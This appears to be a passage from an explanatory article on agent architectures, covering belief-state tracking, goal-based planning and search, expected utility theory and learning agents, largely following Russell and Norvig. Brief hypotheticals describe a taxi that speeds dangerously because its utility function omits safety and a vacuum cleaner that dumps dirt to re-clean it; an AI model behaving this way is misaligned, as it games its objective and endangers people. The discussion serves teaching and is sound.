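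Further along, a truck is reversing into the driveway of a dairy farm, and a loose cow is blocking its way. No designer would have thought to include a variable for that. A structured representation contains objects, such as the truck and the cow, and relations between them, such as blocking. With a dozen vehicles and animals, "x is blocking y" covers 132 pairs. A factored representation would need a variable for each pair, but in a structured one, a single sentence can express the rule that anything blocked has to stop. Schoppers's universal plans were small for much the same reason.

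More expressive representations are often far shorter. According to the third edition, the rules of chess take a page or two in first-order logic, which has objects and relations, but thousands of pages in propositional logic, which lacks them. But reasoning and learning become harder as representations become more expressive, and Russell and Norvig suggest that real systems may need all three kinds of representation at once.

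### Tracking many variables

A belief state can be large even when variables describe each state compactly. With thirty squares, the vacuum cleaner needs one variable for its location and thirty for dirt. These variables allow about 32 billion states, and the belief state assigns a probability to each. If the agent always knows its location and dirt falls on each square independently, thirty separate probabilities are enough.

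That shortcut fails as soon as the variables become correlated, which can happen after a single percept. Suppose the two-square agent considers itself equally likely to be in either square, each square is dirty with probability one half, and an accurate sensor reads "clean". The agent's square must be clean, so the squares cannot both be dirty, but each is still dirty with probability one quarter. An agent that stored only those two probabilities and treated them as independent would assign a probability of 1/16 to both squares being dirty.

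Xavier Boyen and Daphne Koller, in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (1998), show that the variables an agent tracks normally become correlated over time. In their example, each variable directly affects only a few others, yet all of them are correlated by the third time step, or by the second if the agent also receives a percept. To deal with this, they divide the variables into groups and treat the groups as independent. At each step, the agent does a proper update and then discards the correlations between groups.

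This approximation introduces a small error at every step, and the errors could accumulate. Boyen and Koller proved that the total error stays bounded if the world is random enough. They measured randomness by how much probability two states' distributions over the next state have in common. The smallest such overlap for any pair of states is γ. If each approximation adds an error of at most ε, the expected total error never exceeds ε/γ.

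An unseen square in the vacuum world shows why. A clean square becomes dirty on the next step with probability 0.1, and a dirty square stays dirty, so the overlap γ is 0.1 and the bound is ten times the error made in one step. Suppose two agents put the chance of dirt at 0.2 and 0.6. One step later they put it at 0.28 and 0.64, so the gap has shrunk by a tenth. If clean squares stayed clean, γ would be zero and the agents would continue to disagree until one of them looked at the square. The theorem also assumes that the transition model is correct, so it does not protect against a wrong one.

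Boyen and Koller tested the method on a network for monitoring freeway traffic, from a project to build an automated taxi. Its belief state has ten variables. An exact update took 1.72 seconds per time step on a computer of the period, and an approximate one with two groups of five took 0.11 seconds. They measured error as relative entropy, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average error was about 0.0006 over eight runs. With three groups chosen without regard to how the variables affect one another, the average error was 0.13, about two hundred times larger. The theoretical guarantee was much weaker than these results. For the two groups of five, Boyen and Koller calculated a γ of 4 × 10⁻⁸, which allows a total error 25 million times the error of a single step.

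### Actions still come from rules

A model-based reflex agent chooses actions by following rules, as a simple reflex agent does, but its rules apply to the internal state instead of the latest percept. Kaelbling and colleagues divide an agent into a state estimator, which maintains the belief state, and a policy, which turns it into actions. The estimator does the same calculation whatever the agent's purpose. In a model-based reflex agent, the policy is a list of rules that someone has to supply.

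The vacuum cleaner that scored 1,360 had a rule to visit the other square once the chance of dirt there passed one half. That rule works well when the penalty for a move is one point. If the penalty were five points, the same rule would score about 800, which is worse than cleaning both squares once and stopping. Waiting twenty steps between visits would score about 1,000. The agent's beliefs about the dirt would be just as accurate as before, but nothing in its program connects them to the penalty for a move, so someone would have to rewrite the rule.

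The internal state can include what the agent is trying to do. Russell and Norvig give the example of a taxi with a rule to fill up on the way home unless it has at least half a tank. "On the way home" describes the taxi's internal state, not the road, since another taxi could be in the same place at the same time but heading somewhere else. But the taxi uses its destination only as a condition in a rule. Its model could predict where each turning leads, but this design uses the model only to estimate the present, so the rules must already specify which way to turn at every junction to get home.

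## Agents that search for actions that reach a goal

A goal-based agent stores a description of the state it should reach and works out which actions lead there. It has the same kind of world model as a model-based reflex agent, but also uses it to predict the results of possible actions. A goal-based taxi, for example, predicts where it would be after turning left, turning right or going straight on, and chooses an action that leads to its goal. If a passenger asks for the airport, the taxi can work out the route itself, whereas fixed rules for driving home wouldn't get it there.

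In *Solving Problems by Searching*, the next chapter of the third edition, Russell and Norvig treat a goal as a set of world states, and a goal test checks whether a state is in that set. The vacuum world has eight states, and two of them meet the goal "both squares are clean", one with the agent in A and one with it in B. If the agent starts in A and both squares are dirty, the shortest sequence that reaches the goal is Suck, Right, Suck. If the designer adds to the goal that the agent must finish in A, the search returns the same sequence with Left at the end.

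Adopting a goal also simplifies a decision. Russell and Norvig imagine a tourist in Arad, Romania, who wants a suntan, better Romanian and some nightlife without a hangover. The tourist also has a nonrefundable ticket for a flight from Bucharest the next day. Weighing all this would be difficult, but a tourist who adopts the goal of reaching Bucharest can reject any plan that does not get there in time.

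### The program

Russell and Norvig print programs for the two reflex designs, but the third edition leaves the goal-based one as an exercise. One version keeps five things from step to step: a description of the world, a world model, a goal, a plan (empty at first) and the most recent action. For each new percept, it does the following:

1. Update the description, as a model-based reflex agent does.
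2. If the description passes the goal test, do nothing.
3. If the plan is empty, or the model predicts that the rest of it will no longer reach the goal, search for a sequence of actions that will.
4. Remove the first action from the plan, record it as the most recent action and return it.

*Øving 1*, Fjellheim's set of model answers for a University of Oslo course, gives almost the same program, except that the program searches only when its plan is empty. That works as long as every prediction comes true. Russell and Norvig describe a similar agent that ignores its percepts while it carries out a plan, and compare this to acting with its eyes closed. Suppose the tourist plans to drive through Sibiu and Rimnicu Vilcea but arrives in Zerind by mistake. The next action in the plan is to drive to Rimnicu Vilcea, but no road from Zerind goes there. With the check in step 3, the agent makes a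 new plan in Zerind.

The check takes little computation, because the agent makes only one prediction for each remaining action. Keeping the plan also avoids the endless lamp-switching that can happen when the agent replans after every action. However, an agent that keeps any plan that still works may miss a better one, such as a short cut that has just opened.

### New destinations and wet roads

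Suppose a town has 1,000 junctions. A taxi that follows rules needs 999 rules to reach one destination from every other junction, and 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 rules to cover every start and destination. A taxi that plans its route needs only a road map and a destination. If four roads meet at each junction, the map has 4,000 entries, each recording where one exit leads. The planning taxi can use the same map when its destination changes, but a taxi with rules for only one destination needs a new set.

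In a town this small, saving space alone is a weak reason to use the map. Each entry records one of four exits, which takes two bits, so all 999,000 entries fit in a quarter of a megabyte. Russell and Norvig estimate in the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* that storing the best route cost between every pair of points is practical for 10 thousand points but not for 10 million.

The map has a clearer advantage when the town changes. If a road closes, the planner deletes two entries from the map, one for each direction. In the full table, on average about 250 of the 999 entries at each end of the road send the taxi down the now-closed road. Entries at other junctions may now lead to a long detour or send the taxi round in circles. The obvious way to correct the table is to search the new map for every destination, so the designer still needs a planner.

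Russell and Norvig make a similar argument about braking. A reflex taxi brakes when it detects brake lights ahead, and they add in the fourth edition that it "has no idea why". A goal-based taxi brakes because it predicts that no other action will keep it from hitting the car in front. If it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi updates its knowledge of how well its brakes work, and this changes every decision that depends on braking. Someone would have to rewrite many of the reflex taxi's rules to make the same adjustment.

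For example, a car that slows at a steady rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/2a. Suppose the taxi can slow by 7.5 metres per second every second on a dry road and by 5 on a wet one. Its stopping distance on the wet road rises from 15 to 22.5 metres at 54 km/h, and from 60 to 90 metres at 108 km/h. The planner only has to change the value of a to update its predictions about red lights, following distances and overtaking.

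A rule could also refer to that number. "Brake when the obstacle is closer than v²/2a" adapts to rain as soon as the program updates a. Part of the planner's advantage comes from storing each fact in one place, which a program made of rules can do too. But the designer of the rules has to derive that formula in advance, along with others for overtaking and joining a busy road. In the 1995 edition, *Intelligent Agents* calls the goal-based agent "far more flexible". By the third edition, Russell and Norvig had dropped "far" and added the reason that the knowledge behind the agent's decisions is explicit and can be modified.

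### The cost of searching

The price of this flexibility is computation while the agent is running. If b actions are possible in every state and the nearest goal is d actions away, a search that tries all the shorter sequences first may have to generate

b + b² + … + bᵈ

predicted states, or nodes. The last term dominates, so the cost grows roughly as bᵈ. *Solving Problems by Searching* gives figures for b = 10, assuming a computer that generates a million nodes a second and stores each in 1,000 bytes.

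| Actions to the goal | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 milliseconds | 10.6 megabytes |
| 8 | 2 minutes | 103 gigabytes |
| 12 | 13 days | 1 petabyte |
| 16 | 350 years | 10 exabytes |

The search runs out of memory before it runs out of time. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three actions further ahead.

The taxi's road map is much easier to search than these figures suggest. With three ways to leave each junction, there are about 3.5 billion routes of 20 turnings, but they pass through at most 1,000 different junctions. A search that records the junctions it has reached needs to consider each one only once. In Russell and Norvig's example of a square grid, a search to depth 20 without such a record generates about a trillion nodes for about 800 distinct places.

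Remembering helps less when a state describes more than a location. If the taxi also has 20 parcels to deliver, the state must include which ones it has delivered, and the number of states rises from 1,000 to 1,000 × 2²⁰, or about a billion.

### Heuristics and subgoals

A heuristic is an estimate of how far the agent still has to go to reach the goal. The best-known algorithm that uses one is A* (pronounced "A-star"). For each place it could explore next, A* adds the distance travelled so far to the estimated distance remaining, then explores the place with the lowest total. For the journey from Arad to Bucharest, the estimate is the straight-line distance from each place to Bucharest.

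| Town | Road distance from Arad | Straight line to Bucharest | Total | Order explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibiu | 140 | 253 | 393 | 1 |
| Rimnicu Vilcea | 220 | 193 | 413 | 2 |
| Fagaras | 239 | 176 | 415 | 3 |
| Pitesti | 317 | 100 | 417 | 4 |
| Bucharest, via Pitesti | 418 | 0 | 418 | Goal |
| Timisoara | 118 | 329 | 447 | Never |
| Zerind | 75 | 374 | 449 | Never |

Exploring Fagaras produces a route to Bucharest of length 450, but A* continues because a route through Pitesti could be as short as 417. It then explores Pitesti, finds a route of length 418, and stops. Straight lines are never longer than roads, so any route through Timisoara must be at least 447 long. The search explores five towns, including Arad. Without an estimate of the remaining distance, the same procedure would explore twelve.

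Both routes to Bucharest pass the goal test. A* selects the shorter one because Russell and Norvig's definition of a search problem includes a path cost as well as a goal. An agent needs a more general way to compare outcomes when its goals conflict or when it cannot be certain of reaching them.

A designer can often find a heuristic by removing some of the problem's rules. The straight-line distance is how long the route would be if the taxi could drive across fields. In the 8-puzzle, a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. If tiles could slide over one another, the number of moves in the shortest solution would be the sum of each tile's distance from its proper place. Russell and Norvig tested searches on random puzzles and averaged the results. For puzzles that take ten moves, a search with no heuristic generated 47,127 nodes. A* generated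 93 when it counted the tiles out of place, and 39 when it added up their distances.

The amount of searching usually still grows exponentially, but more slowly. With the better of those two heuristics, A* generated 1,641 nodes for puzzles of 24 moves, about as many as a search with no heuristic would generate if there were only 1.26 choices per move. On some problems, A* may need a very large search even with a very accurate heuristic. Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum cleaner that can clean any square without visiting it. If 30 squares are dirty, every cleaning order is equally good, so A* may have to work through about a billion combinations of clean and dirty squares even if its estimates are never off by more than one.

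An agent can save more time by accepting a slightly worse plan. Weighted A* multiplies the estimate of the remaining cost by a number greater than one, which makes the search head more directly for the goal. In one grid example from the fourth edition, doubling the estimate cut the number of states explored to a seventh and made the route 5% more costly.

Subgoals divide one long search into several short ones. In the earlier table, finding a plan of 12 actions took 13 days. If the agent knows a state it should pass through after six actions, it can do two searches of about 1.1 million nodes each, which together take about two seconds. With subgoals after four and eight actions, the three searches together take about a thirtieth of a second.

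The savings depend on having good subgoals. A tourist who decides to go through Fagaras has a short search but ends up with a route of 450 instead of 418. Subgoals can also interfere with one another. A player who puts tiles 1 to 4 of the 8-puzzle in place will probably have to move some of them again to place the other four.

Online map services combine search with stored answers. According to the fourth edition, they find the best route among tens of millions of points in milliseconds, about a million times faster than standard search algorithms. Their most important technique is to calculate some route costs in advance. With 20 landmarks and 10 million points, a service would store 400 million costs to and from the landmarks, instead of 100 trillion for all pairs of points. It then uses the stored costs to estimate the remaining cost of a route during a search.

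### Shakey and STRIPS

A team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built two complete versions of Shakey, the first robot with a logical, goal-based design. According to *Shakey the Robot*, the 1969 version was a vehicle with a television camera and other sensors, and a computer controlled it by radio. The team improved the programs and replaced the computer for the 1971 version.

The 1969 robot had trouble both making plans and carrying them out. According to *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, a set of course notes from Williams College, it constructed plans with a theorem prover, which was too inefficient to find any but trivial ones. It then carried out its plans without checking whether they were working, and almost all the longer ones failed at some point because of problems such as slipping wheels and measurement errors. Even if each action works nine times out of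 ten, a plan of 20 actions succeeds only 12% of the time.

SRI's new planner was STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) presented it as a new way of applying theorem proving to problem solving. STRIPS describes a state as a list of facts, such as "the robot is in room 1". Each action has three lists of facts: those that must hold before the robot can take it, those it makes true and those it makes false. STRIPS treats everything else as unchanged, so the designer does not have to specify that driving through a door leaves the boxes in the other rooms where they are.

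The planner also uses these lists to find subgoals. Suppose the goal is to have a box in room 3, and the box is in room 2. The robot could push it through the connecting door, but must first be next to the box. That becomes a subgoal, which requires the robot to get to room 2. STRIPS works back in this way until it reaches an action that the robot can take immediately.

A second program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried out the sequence of preprogrammed actions that STRIPS produced (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). In the 1971 design, special-purpose programs handled the details of finding paths and moving objects, so the planner could work with high-level actions. This kept its plans short, which matters a great deal when the amount of search grows as bᵈ.

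### Destinations without a search

The taxi with a rule about filling up on the way home also has a destination, but is still a reflex agent in Russell and Norvig's scheme. (They cut this example from the fourth edition.) If the destination changes to the airport and no rule covers the airport, the taxi has no way to choose which way to turn.

Adding rules can hide this difference. A taxi with all 999,000 entries accepts any destination in town and can drive exactly as a planner would, as long as the roads stay the same.

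One exercise in the textbook's online collection, aimacode's *Artificial Intelligence AIMA Exercises*, is to decide whether a thermostat is a simple reflex, model-based reflex or goal-based agent. It is best classed as a reflex agent that receives the temperature setting as part of its percept. The setting is a goal in the everyday sense, and anyone can change it without changing the rules, but the thermostat only compares the temperature with the setting and never predicts how the heater will affect the room.

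Machine learning researchers build agents like this on a larger scale using goal-conditioned policies. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal and the agent's percepts or estimate of the current state, and returns an action. It is usually a neural network trained on many attempts to reach many different goals. A taxi's policy could learn from recorded trips. A trip through 20 different junctions shows how to get from each junction to every later one, which gives 190 examples. The network can also return an action for a start and destination that did not appear together in training, though that action may be wrong.

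Like the full table, such a policy can act without searching, because the computation was done during training. It also shares the table's weakness when a road closes. Unless it receives information about closures and has learned to use it, it may keep sending the taxi to the closed road until someone retrains it. A planner can also accept new kinds of goal, such as "reach the airport without crossing the bridge", if its model can represent them. A policy trained with only junction names as input cannot accept that request.

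A program can combine a goal-conditioned policy with planning. The policy can handle short trips while a planner chooses the subgoals, much as Shakey's planner relied on special-purpose programs for the details. The policy's network might also have learned to do something like a search, which would be hard to detect just by watching the taxi drive on familiar roads.

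## Agents that maximise expected utility

A taxi has to get a passenger to the airport for a flight that leaves in 60 minutes. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten, and 90 when there is a jam. The goal of catching the flight does little to help the taxi choose between them. If its model predicts only the most likely outcome, both routes pass the goal test, and a search for the shortest path picks B and misses one flight in ten. Adding goals does not help either. If the passenger wants to be certain of catching the flight and also to arrive within 25 minutes, neither route meets both goals, and the taxi cannot tell which failure is worse.

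In the "Intelligent Agents" chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition), Russell and Norvig give two cases where goals are inadequate: an agent's goals may conflict, or it may have several goals without being certain of reaching any of them. A utility function gives each state a number instead of a pass or fail, so the agent can weigh how good an outcome is against how likely it is.

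### The rule and the two routes

Lecture slides from the University of Massachusetts, UMass' *Making Simple Decisions* (2011), give the rule in one line. The agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a | e) = Σ P(s′ | a, e) U(s′), summing over the possible resulting states s′

Here e is the evidence, everything the agent has perceived so far. The probabilities come from the agent's belief state and transition model, and U is its utility function.

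A single goal is a special case of a utility function, in which U is 1 in states that meet the goal and 0 in all others. The sum is then the probability of reaching the goal, so the agent maximises its chance of success. That agent would take Route A, even if the journey lasted 59 minutes, because saving time adds no utility.

To compare time with the flight, suppose that catching the flight is worth v minutes of the passenger's time. Route A scores v − 30. Route B scores

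0.9 × (v − 20) + 0.1 × (−90) = 0.9v − 27

A wins only when v is more than 30. If A took 59 minutes, it would win only when v was more than 320.

Probabilities and utilities enter the sum separately, so the agent can revise one without changing the other. If missing the flight means a two-hour wait, so that v is 120, Route A scores 90 and Route B scores 81. If a radio report of light traffic then lowers the chance of a jam to 0.05, Route B scores 90.5 and the taxi should switch to it.

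An agent can use the same arithmetic to work out how much information is worth. If the taxi could find out for certain whether B was jammed, it would take B nine times out of ten and A otherwise, for an average of 99. That is 9 more than it can expect without knowing, so checking is worth a delay of up to nine minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes I. J. Good's 1967 proof that an agent of this kind will always look at relevant evidence if doing so takes no time or other resources. An agent with only a goal can work out that a report would improve its chances, but not how long to wait for one.

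### What the numbers mean

An agent that considers only the worst case needs to know which outcomes are better, but not by how much. Russell and Song, in *Rational Decisions*, a set of Berkeley lecture slides, show why an agent that compares averages needs to know both. Suppose one action leads to 0 or 40 and another to 20 or 30, with equal probability in each case. The second has the better average, 25 against 20. Squaring every number leaves the four outcomes in the same order, and the second action still has the better worst case, but the first now has the better average, 800 against 650.

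The differences between utilities therefore matter, and the usual way to measure them is to offer gambles. A passenger who finds the two routes equally attractive when B has a 5% chance of a jam must value the flight at 130 minutes, because the scores are equal at that value of v. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding a constant to all of them changes no decision.

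### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

It is not obvious that a sensible agent should care about averages at all. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that the rule follows from four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities:

1. **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
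3. **Continuity.** If Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
4. **Independence.** If X is at least as good as Y, it remains so when the agent mixes each with the same chance of some third lottery Z.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, using a longer list of axioms.

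Russell and Song describe a well-known defence of transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to get C back. It can repeat these trades until it has no money left.

Continuity can hold even when one outcome is death. Few people would say they would risk their lives for $10, but people do cross the street to pick up a $10 note, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A taxi that drives at all also accepts a small risk of a fatal crash in exchange for a shorter journey.

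### Behaving as if, and computing

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences, not how it arrives at its choices. In the 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig state that any rational agent "can be described as possessing a utility function". In the third edition, they state more strongly that such an agent must behave as if it had one. This follows almost automatically from their definition of rationality, because the performance measure itself can serve as the utility function.

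A utility-based agent stores a utility function and calculates with it, but a program can be rational without doing so. The three-line vacuum program, for example, is rational under the original scoring and contains no utilities. Russell and Song make the same point with a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe. The theorem is therefore not an argument for building utility-based agents.

The practical argument for building agents that maximise expected utility is that one general algorithm works with any utility function, so a designer can change what the agent is for without rewriting how it decides. When the penalty for a move rose from one point to five, the vacuum cleaner with a rule about the chance of dirt needed a new rule, whereas a utility-based cleaner would need only the new penalty.

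Philosophers disagree about whether a person's utility function measures something real, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient summary of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out both views. For a utility-based program there is nothing to dispute, because the numbers are in its memory. For other systems, an observer can only fit a utility function to their choices, as researchers have done with language models, and a good fit does not show that the system stores one. (There is also an argument that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, which would make the description empty.)

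### Must preferences be complete?

A designer who has to put a value in minutes on a missed flight or a broken arm may reasonably doubt that there is a right answer. In the standard example from philosophy, someone choosing between the army and the priesthood may prefer neither, even after a slight rise in the army salary. That person cannot be indifferent between the two careers, because then even the smallest rise would make them prefer the army. Their preferences have a gap, which completeness does not allow.

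Having to choose does not fill a gap in someone's preferences, since people can pick arbitrarily. An agent can also work with such gaps by using several utility functions and rejecting an option only if they all rank the same alternative above it. If the taxi can only narrow v to between 20 and 60, both routes are acceptable, but if it can narrow v to between 40 and 60, only Route A is.

The main argument for completeness is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an agent with such a gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The agent does not prefer either one to the other, and adding a dollar to either or taking one away would not change that. If it owns the egg, it could swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against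 its preferences, but together they leave it with its original egg and one dollar less.

The agent could avoid this trap by refusing either swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs a longer series of offers in which an agent that looks ahead and guards against such losses still pays at the first step. His proof assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still available, so an egg the agent has already given up should not affect its later choices.

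*There are no coherence theorems* rejects that assumption. An agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it can foresee the offers and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy protects it from all traps of this type and never makes it act against a preference. Gustafsson is concerned with what rationality requires, and that dispute remains open. For someone building an agent, the essay has the stronger argument, because a program can easily keep a list of what it has turned down. The possibility of exploitation is therefore a weak reason to give a program complete preferences. Convenience may be a better reason, since a single utility function always produces a ranking.

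### Allais and the independence axiom

The best-known objection to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

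Many people prefer L2 to L1 because they would rather have the certain $2,400. Many of the same people prefer L3 to L4, since they may well get nothing either way. No utility function is consistent with both preferences. The last column is the same within each pair, so it cancels out and leaves the same comparison in both pairs. Preferring L2 requires 0.34 U($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 U($2,500) + 0.01 U($0), and preferring L3 requires it to be smaller.

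One reply is that the table omits regret. Someone who turns down a certain $2,400 and wins nothing will regret the choice, so the $0 in L1 is a worse outcome than the $0 in L3. This removes the contradiction, but the same reasoning could be used to explain away almost any violation of the axioms, unless there is some limit on how finely an agent may distinguish outcomes.

Gustafsson replies that people with such preferences will pay for something they could have had for free. Suppose you prefer $1 million for certain to a coin flip for $3 million, but also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. You hold a ticket that gives you the coin flip with probability two-thirds and otherwise nothing. If you get the coin flip, someone will offer to swap it for $1 million, and you know that you will accept. Your ticket therefore amounts to a two-in-three chance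 of $1 million. You prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million, so you pay a small fee for the same ticket without the offer. You could have had that chance for free by keeping the original ticket and refusing the swap.

You would escape by resolving in advance to refuse and then sticking to it. Gustafsson argues against this, again because he thinks only the remaining options should matter. So the defence of independence depends on the same disputed assumption as the defence of completeness. His argument for the form of independence that the theorem needs also assumes that preferences are complete.

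Others give up the axiom. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p¹·² and utility is simply money, L1 is worth about $2,398 and L2 $2,400, while L3 is worth $661 and L4 $658, so the agent prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, as people commonly do. In the airport example, the same agent takes Route A whenever v is more than about 14, instead of 30.

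Ordinary expected utility can represent caution only through a utility function in which each extra dollar adds less than the last. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this has absurd consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. An agent that refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse one between losing $1,000 and winning any sum.

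Dropping independence makes an agent harder to program. An agent that maximises ordinary expected utility can evaluate each branch of a decision separately and then average the results. Rachael Briggs has objected that agents who follow Buchak's theory lose a valuable way of simplifying their decisions. Buchak maintains in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that such agents are still rational.

### When the utility function and the performance measure disagree

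The performance measure belongs to whoever judges the agent, and the utility function is part of the agent's program. *Intelligent Agents* describes the utility function as essentially an internalised copy of the performance measure. If the two agree, an agent that maximises expected utility is also rational according to the performance measure, but nothing in the design ensures that they agree.

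A disagreement between the designer's values and the passenger's matters only if it changes the order of the available actions. Suppose the passenger values the flight at 120 minutes but the designer has set v at 40. The taxi still takes Route A, and nobody would notice the mistake. If the designer has set v at 20, the taxi takes Route B, which leaves the passenger worse off by an average of nine minutes a trip.

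An agent with more options is more likely to sacrifice something its utility function leaves out. The taxi's utility function counts travel time and whether the passenger catches the flight, but not safety. This omission does no harm when the taxi can only choose between two equally safe routes. If it can also drive at twice the speed limit, it will do so to save a single minute. The taxi is planning correctly, and a better planner would only find more ways to save time that make the trip less safe.

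The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt in order to clean it up again has a different fault. Its performance measure is wrong, so it would do this even if its utility function matched that measure exactly.

Errors in an agent's estimates can mislead it even when its utility function is correct. Russell and Song call one such problem the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten routes are equally good, and the taxi's estimate for each is right on average but typically off by five minutes, with errors that follow a bell curve. The taxi picks the route with the best estimate, which is usually one where the error was favourable. On average, that route will look nearly eight minutes better than it is. With a hundred routes, the difference is more than twelve minutes.

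### The cost of maximising

Searching ahead takes even more computation when outcomes are uncertain. With three actions to choose from at each step, there are 59,049 sequences of ten actions, but if each action can turn out in two ways, the agent has to consider about 60 million sequences of actions and outcomes. A utility-based agent also cannot stop at the first plan that works, as a goal-based agent can, because another plan may be better.

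Russell and Norvig noted in the 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents* that a goal sometimes gives the same decisions as a utility function with less work. For the two routes, any v above 30 leads to the same choice as the goal of being certain to catch the flight, so the designer can do the calculation once and give the taxi that goal.

Deliberation also takes time that the agent could spend acting. If v is 40, Route A is one minute better than Route B, so a taxi that spends two minutes working this out before leaving would have done better to pick at random. The third edition concludes that perfect rationality is usually unachievable in practice.

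Storing probabilities was a further obstacle, because a full belief state over even thirty yes-or-no variables was too large. In 1988 Eric Horvitz and colleagues proposed maximising expected utility as a basis for AI, and Judea Pearl's book of the same year made this much more practical by setting out Bayesian networks, which record only how each variable depends on the few that directly influence it. If none of the thirty variables depends directly on more than three others, 240 numbers are enough to specify the full belief state. Adding the agent's possible actions and its utility function to such a network produces a decision network, from which a program can calculate the best action.

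The designer still has to supply the network's structure, its probabilities and the utilities, unless the agent can learn them. An agent can also learn a value for each action without a model of what the action does.

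## Learning agents and their four parts

In the examples so far, a designer has supplied the rules, the map and the value of catching a flight. *Intelligent Agents* recounts that in 1950 Alan Turing estimated how much work it would take to program intelligent machines by hand and concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He proposed building machines that learn and then teaching them.

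A learning agent uses its experience to improve its own program. Russell and Norvig use the sphex wasp as an example of an agent that doesn't learn. The wasp stings a caterpillar, drags it to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and then drags it inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches away during the check, she drags it back to the burrow and checks again. She will do this dozens of times without changing her plan.

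Russell and Norvig divide a learning agent into four parts:

- **The performance element** takes in percepts and chooses actions. It is a complete agent program of any of the kinds described so far.
- **The critic** reports how well the agent is doing against a fixed performance standard.
- **The learning element** uses the critic's reports to change the performance element.
- **The problem generator** suggests actions that may not be the best available but will teach the agent something.

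### One cycle in the taxi

The third edition describes one cycle of learning in the automated taxi. The performance element makes a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic. The critic observes the other drivers' shocking language and reports it to the learning element, which forms a rule that the turn was a bad action and adds the rule to the performance element. The problem generator might then suggest trying the brakes on different road surfaces, which earns no fares but shows how far the taxi travels before it stops.

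The critic needs a standard because percepts do not come marked as good or bad. A taxi's microphone picks up shouting only as a pattern of sound, so without a standard the taxi could learn to seek out shouting as easily as to avoid it. Russell and Norvig make the same point about a chess program, which may receive a percept showing that it has checkmated its opponent but still needs a standard to count that as a success.

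The learning element has the hardest task in this example. The taxi turned quickly, crossed three lanes, and perhaps did not signal. The shouting does not show which of these was the mistake, so the new rule could forbid too much (all left turns) or too little (left turns at this one junction). Working out which choices deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

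The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* drops the example of the three-lane turn. Its taxi has not learned that people dislike loud noises, and sounds its horn continuously to warn pedestrians that it is coming. The pedestrians cover their ears, swear and possibly cut the wires to the horn, and the taxi uses these reactions as evidence for updating its utility function.

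### Learning is an addition to the other designs

The fourth edition says that a designer can build any type of agent with or without learning. The performance element determines what there is to learn. For example, the three-lane taxi learned a rule, while the taxi with the horn learned a utility.

| Performance element | What the taxi could learn | What it could learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | A rule against sudden turns across traffic | Other drivers' reactions |
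| Model-based reflex | How fast it slows down on a wet road | The distance it takes to stop |
| Goal-based | Which roads connect, and which have closed | Its own trips |
| Utility-based | How much passengers dislike violent manoeuvres | Missing tips |

The second and third rows do not need a critic. If the taxi's model predicted a stopping distance of 15 metres on a wet road and the taxi took 22.5, the model was wrong, regardless of what the passengers thought of the ride. According to the fourth edition, making a model more accurate is almost always a good idea regardless of the performance standard, although a simple model that is slightly wrong can need less computation. Learning a rule or a utility requires the standard. A taxi that gets no tips after a rough ride can learn from this only if the standard counts lost tips as bad.

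The vacuum cleaner that wrongly assumed clean squares stay clean could have corrected itself in this way, because dirt kept appearing in its own square. If it had found new dirt on 20 of 200 steps, it could have estimated the probability of new dirt at 0.1 per step and applied this to the other square.

With learning switched off, the performance element still chooses actions by itself, using rules, search or expected utility, so learning is not a fifth way of choosing them.

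### Samuel's checkers program

Russell and Norvig trace the learning agent design back at least as far as a program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) showed that a computer can learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. Samuel gave the program the rules, a "sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, but not how much each feature should count or even whether it was good or bad.

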